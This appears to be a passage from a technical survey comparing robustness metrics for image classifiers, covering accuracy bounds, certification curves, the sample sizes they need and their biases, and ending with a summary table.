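Tibo and colleagues keep robustness separate from accuracy but also show how to combine the two. A classifier is right on a perturbed input if it was right on the original and the perturbation changed neither the true label nor the classifier's answer. Accuracy on perturbed inputs is therefore at least the original accuracy minus the probability that the label changes and the probability that the answer changes. For example, if a classifier has 92% accuracy, its answers change 3% of the time and the labels never change, its accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least 89%.

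Scoring accuracy and stability separately has a statistical advantage, because measuring stability (whether answers change) requires no labels. An evaluator with 10,000 labelled photographs and a million unlabelled ones could estimate accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points and stability to within 0.14 points.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) combines correctness and consistency in one score. An input fails if the classifier labels it incorrectly or if more than a share κ of nearby inputs get a different label. If 8% of inputs are incorrect, 10% are inconsistent and 4% are both, then 14% fail and the score is 86%.

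A metric that includes accuracy is also affected by uncertainty in the labels. Zhang and Sun note that more than a third of CIFAR-10 images received uncertain labels when people relabelled them. They prove that such uncertainty puts an upper bound on any classifier's combined score, and that this bound rises with κ. A score below 100% may therefore partly reflect ambiguous images, and a larger test set wouldn't change this.

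Maho and colleagues report accuracy and half-distortion separately, which leaves the user to decide how to weigh them. One ResNet50 had 77.9% accuracy and a half-distortion of 0.10 grey levels out of 255. An adversarially trained version had 60.8% accuracy and a half-distortion of 2.56. By the exponential rule, the trained version becomes more accurate once the attacker can use a distortion of about 0.04. At a distortion of 0.5, the trained version would be right on 53% of images and the other network on 2%. If the attacker's distortion budget is known, the combined score compares the networks directly, but otherwise the two separate numbers are more useful.

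### One number or a guarantee for each confidence level

A single score is the same for every prediction, but a user may want to know how far to trust a particular one. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) provide a curve that gives a radius for each level of the classifier's confidence. They measure the radius and confidence of many sampled images. The curve's height at confidence κ is the smallest radius among the samples with confidence of at least κ.

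Blohm and colleagues claim only that few inputs have a radius below the curve, so they don't need to estimate the population minimum, which the smallest radius in a sample estimates poorly. They use an ε-net, a sample large enough to include a point from every region of a given kind whose probability is at least ε. Here, each region contains the inputs with a radius below some value and a confidence of at least κ. The region below the curve's height at κ contains no sampled points, so its probability is less than ε. If at least a share p of inputs has confidence κ or higher, a share of less than ε/p of those inputs has a radius below the curve.

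With ε = 0.01%, p = 1% and 99% confidence, the limit is 1%, and the method needs 989,534 images. With ε = 0.25% and p = 5%, the limit is 5%, and the method needs 31,635. These figures don't depend on the size of the images or the network, because the proof uses only two numbers per image.

Loose constants account for part of the larger sample size. A test of one radius and one confidence level, both chosen in advance, would need about 53,000 images. To cover every combination, we can divide the confidence scale into about 200,000 levels, with at most 0.0005% of inputs strictly between neighbouring levels, and apply the union bound. This gives the same guarantee with about 184,000 images.

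The images in the experiments were also not independent draws from D, which is a more serious problem. For CIFAR-10, Blohm and colleagues added noise to about 10,000 photographs, so the million samples contained about 99 noisy copies of each. With 10,000 independent images, their formula supports only ε = 0.72%, and at p = 1% the limit rises from 1% to 72%. The original guarantee still holds for noisy versions of those particular photographs.

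Blohm and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee that allows the distribution they sample from to differ from the true one. If no event's probability differs by more than Λ between the two, the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p − Λ). A Λ of 0.1 percentage points raises the 1% limit to 12%, and a Λ of 0.5 points raises it above 100%.

Of 230 runs with 40 networks, 211 produced curves that were consistent with the guarantee on separate test images. This included 78 of the 80 runs that used radii from formal verification software and 133 of the 150 that used radii from an attack. An attack can overestimate a radius, which makes the curve too high for the true radii. The largest network had over nine million parameters, and checking its adversarially trained version took about five hours per run.

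Blohm and colleagues attribute 14 of the 19 violations to possible problems with particular data splits. They consider the remaining 5 in 180 runs close to the permitted error rate of 1%. If the runs were independent and each failed 1% of the time, five or more failures would occur only about 4% of the time. But the check is also noisy, because at the highest confidence levels it may use only about 130 test images, so two images below the curve count as a violation. Even if the true share below the curve were 0.5%, such a violation would occur 14% of the time.

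### Should ease of estimation matter at all?

Some would argue that the precision of an estimate should never influence what an evaluator measures, since a precise estimate of the wrong quantity can mislead more than an imprecise estimate of the right one. For example, with 10,000 test images, the 95% interval around the 88.55% quantile accuracy of Robey and colleagues' network would extend only 1.4 points either way. That could reassure someone worried about attackers, although the network withstands an attack on fewer than 1% of images. Tibo and colleagues' rule that a definition of robustness must not refer to the tools for measuring it also supports this view.

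Some arguments for intermediate metrics don't rely on convenience. Rice and colleagues think it "very likely" that people want something between the average and the worst case, and Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case requirements overcompensate for rare events. That may be true of faulty sensors or bad weather, but not of an attacker who can search for those rare events.

A metric can also be meant to measure what an attacker with limited resources can do. Maho and colleagues measured a half-distortion of 2.77 for the standard ResNet50 when the attacker saw only the predicted label, compared with 0.10 when the attacker had full access. The 2.77 is far too high as an estimate of the median radius, but it has no attack gap if the goal is to measure what that particular attack can do with 5,000 queries.

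The objection seems right that the choice of population value should depend on the threat. An evaluator should then use ease of estimation to choose between estimators of that value, or between upper and lower limits on it. If no estimator is accurate enough, the evaluator can report a metric that is easier to estimate, but shouldn't present it as the original one.

### The metrics compared

In the table, n is the number of draws and k is the number of attempts per request. The bounds cover sampling error but not the biases in the fourth column.

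| Metric | What it estimates | Range | Main bias | Bound | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs labelled correctly | 0 to 1 | Upwards after tuning on the test set | Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding | One classification per image |
| Accuracy under attack | Share still correct after a given attack | 0 to 1 | Upwards as an estimate of robust accuracy | Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding | One attack per image |
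| Certified accuracy from smoothing | Share correct with a proven radius of at least ε | 0 to 1 | Downwards, and zero above the cap | Clopper-Pearson | Up to 100,000 noisy copies per image |
| Probabilistic robustness | Average chance of a correct answer under stated noise | 0 to 1 | None if the noise distribution is right | Hoeffding on per-image averages | One or more draws per image |
| Quantile accuracy | Share of inputs with a failure rate of at most ρ | 0 to 1 | Either way with few draws | Binomial per image, Hoeffding across images | About 3/ρ draws per image |
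| q-norm of the loss | Loss weighted towards the worst noise | 0 upwards, no limit | Downwards with random draws | None unless the loss is bounded | Hundreds of gradient steps per image |
| CVaR of the loss | Average of the worst share α of losses | Same as the loss | Slightly downwards | Brown or Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz, for bounded losses | Only about αn draws inform the estimate |
| Clipped mean radius | Average radius up to a cap | 0 to the cap | Upwards from attacks, downwards from clipping | Hoeffding, multiplied by the cap | One minimum-distance attack per image |
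| Median radius | Distance that half of correctly classified inputs withstand | 0 upwards, no limit | Upwards from attacks | Binomial interval for quantiles | One minimum-distance attack per image |
| GREAT Score | Average confidence margin on generated images | 0 to 1.25 | Measures confidence instead of distance | Hoeffding | One classification per image |
| Radius by confidence level | Radius that few inputs at or above a confidence level fall below | 0 upwards, no limit | Upwards from attacks | ε-net | About 30,000 to a million radii |
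| Attack success rate | Share of requests that succeed within k attempts | 0 to 1 | Either way from the judge's mistakes | Hoeffding across requests | Up to k responses and verdicts per request |
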